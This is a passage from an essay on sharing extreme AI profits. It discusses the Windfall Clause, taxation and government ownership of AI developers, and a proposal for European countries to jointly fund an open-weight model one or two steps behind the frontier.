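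Court cases may take too long. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge didn't decide on remedies until September 2025. An AI developer could gain and use a large lead in much less time.

### Would a developer give its winnings away?

*The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI developers make a binding commitment to donate a significant share of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. Developers would make this commitment before any of them is close to winning. The money would benefit humanity broadly, especially people harmed by the technology.

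Suppose a developer promises to give away half of any yearly profit above 1 percent of world output, which is about $1.2 trillion. If it earned $3 trillion in a year, it would give away $900 billion. The promise costs little now, because such profits are unlikely. A developer that put the chance of earning $3 trillion in a year at 1 percent would have an expected cost of $9 billion for that year.

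*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds that the clause could make a race safer, because developers would compete for a smaller prize. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, suppose each developer has pledged half of its winnings and values a dollar given to good causes at 60 cents. Winning is then worth 0.8 instead of 1, and losing to a hated rival is worth 0.3 instead of nothing. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.32, which lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 68 percent.

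The threshold is a serious weakness. Nvidia's profit is only about 0.2 percent of world output at its latest quarterly rate, and Anthropic's would be similar in 2036 if Damodaran's forecast came true. With a 1 percent threshold, both companies could make their owners enormously rich without giving anything away. A lower threshold would collect more, but fewer developers would sign. A developer could also keep its reported profit down by spending more of its income on research.

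Promises can also change. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, reportedly at 100 times the original amount for Microsoft's first $1 billion investment, with anything further going to OpenAI's non-profit. In its 2025 reorganisation, OpenAI replaced these capped stakes with ordinary shares, and the non-profit received about 26 percent of the company. If OpenAI makes extreme profits, the non-profit will probably get a much smaller part of them than it would have under the original arrangement.

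### Could the public take a share instead?

A government can tax a developer's profits whether or not the developer wants to share them. The federal tax on American companies' profits is 21 percent, so the tax on a $3 trillion profit would be $630 billion. A government could set a higher rate for extreme profits, much as Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent. But *Democratising AI* (2023) reports a concern that taxes might not be enough if a few developers made monopoly profits. A company can also postpone its tax bill for years by reinvesting, since American law lets it deduct most domestic research and equipment costs immediately.

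Government ownership avoids that problem, because shares gain value even when a company reinvests everything. The US government has owned about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel since 2025, so a stake in an AI developer is conceivable. But a government that earned money from a monopoly would have less reason to encourage competitors. If its shares carried votes, it would also gain more control over a very powerful technology.

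Neither approach helps other countries unless the developer's home country shares the money. Athey and Scott Morton show that a country can lose overall when it imports AI, because the profits go abroad while displaced workers earn less at home. The importing country could tax the use of AI. A supplier already charging the most that businesses would pay couldn't pass the tax on without losing customers. The supplier could threaten to withdraw the model, though, and a country without a good alternative might give in.

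### A shared model one or two steps behind

Garicano and Saa-Requejo's proposal would give those countries an alternative. They want middle powers, such as European countries, to pay jointly for an open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier. It would preserve competition if one developer tried to lock in its customers, and its users would still have a capable model if the leading country cut off access to its own. The month after Garicano and Saa-Requejo published the idea, Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight, whereas they could have kept using an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

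The project looks easily affordable for a group of rich countries. Dylan Patel estimates that most leading Chinese developers have only 100 to 200 megawatts of computing power each. At ordinary prices, that much computing power costs $1 billion to $3 billion a year. Recruiting good researchers and keeping politics out of the project could be harder. Meta and xAI have struggled to keep up despite spending far more, though they were aiming for the frontier itself.

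One reader objected that if models become cheap and similar, Europe should use them instead of paying for another. That is reasonable while several developers compete and Chinese companies publish models for free. The shared model is insurance in case that changes, and it can be worth paying for even if nobody ever needs it.

The shared project would protect customers much less if one developer gained a lead of several years. It would have trouble staying one or two steps behind, particularly if the leader stopped selling its best model and left nothing to imitate. The project could still limit prices for work that older models do well, but the leader could charge what it liked for the rest.

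Publishing the model also creates a safety risk that grows with the model's abilities. A developer can shut off a model that turns out to be dangerous, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall published weights. The countries would have to decide in advance what their model should never be able to do, and that limit might eventually leave it more than two steps behind.
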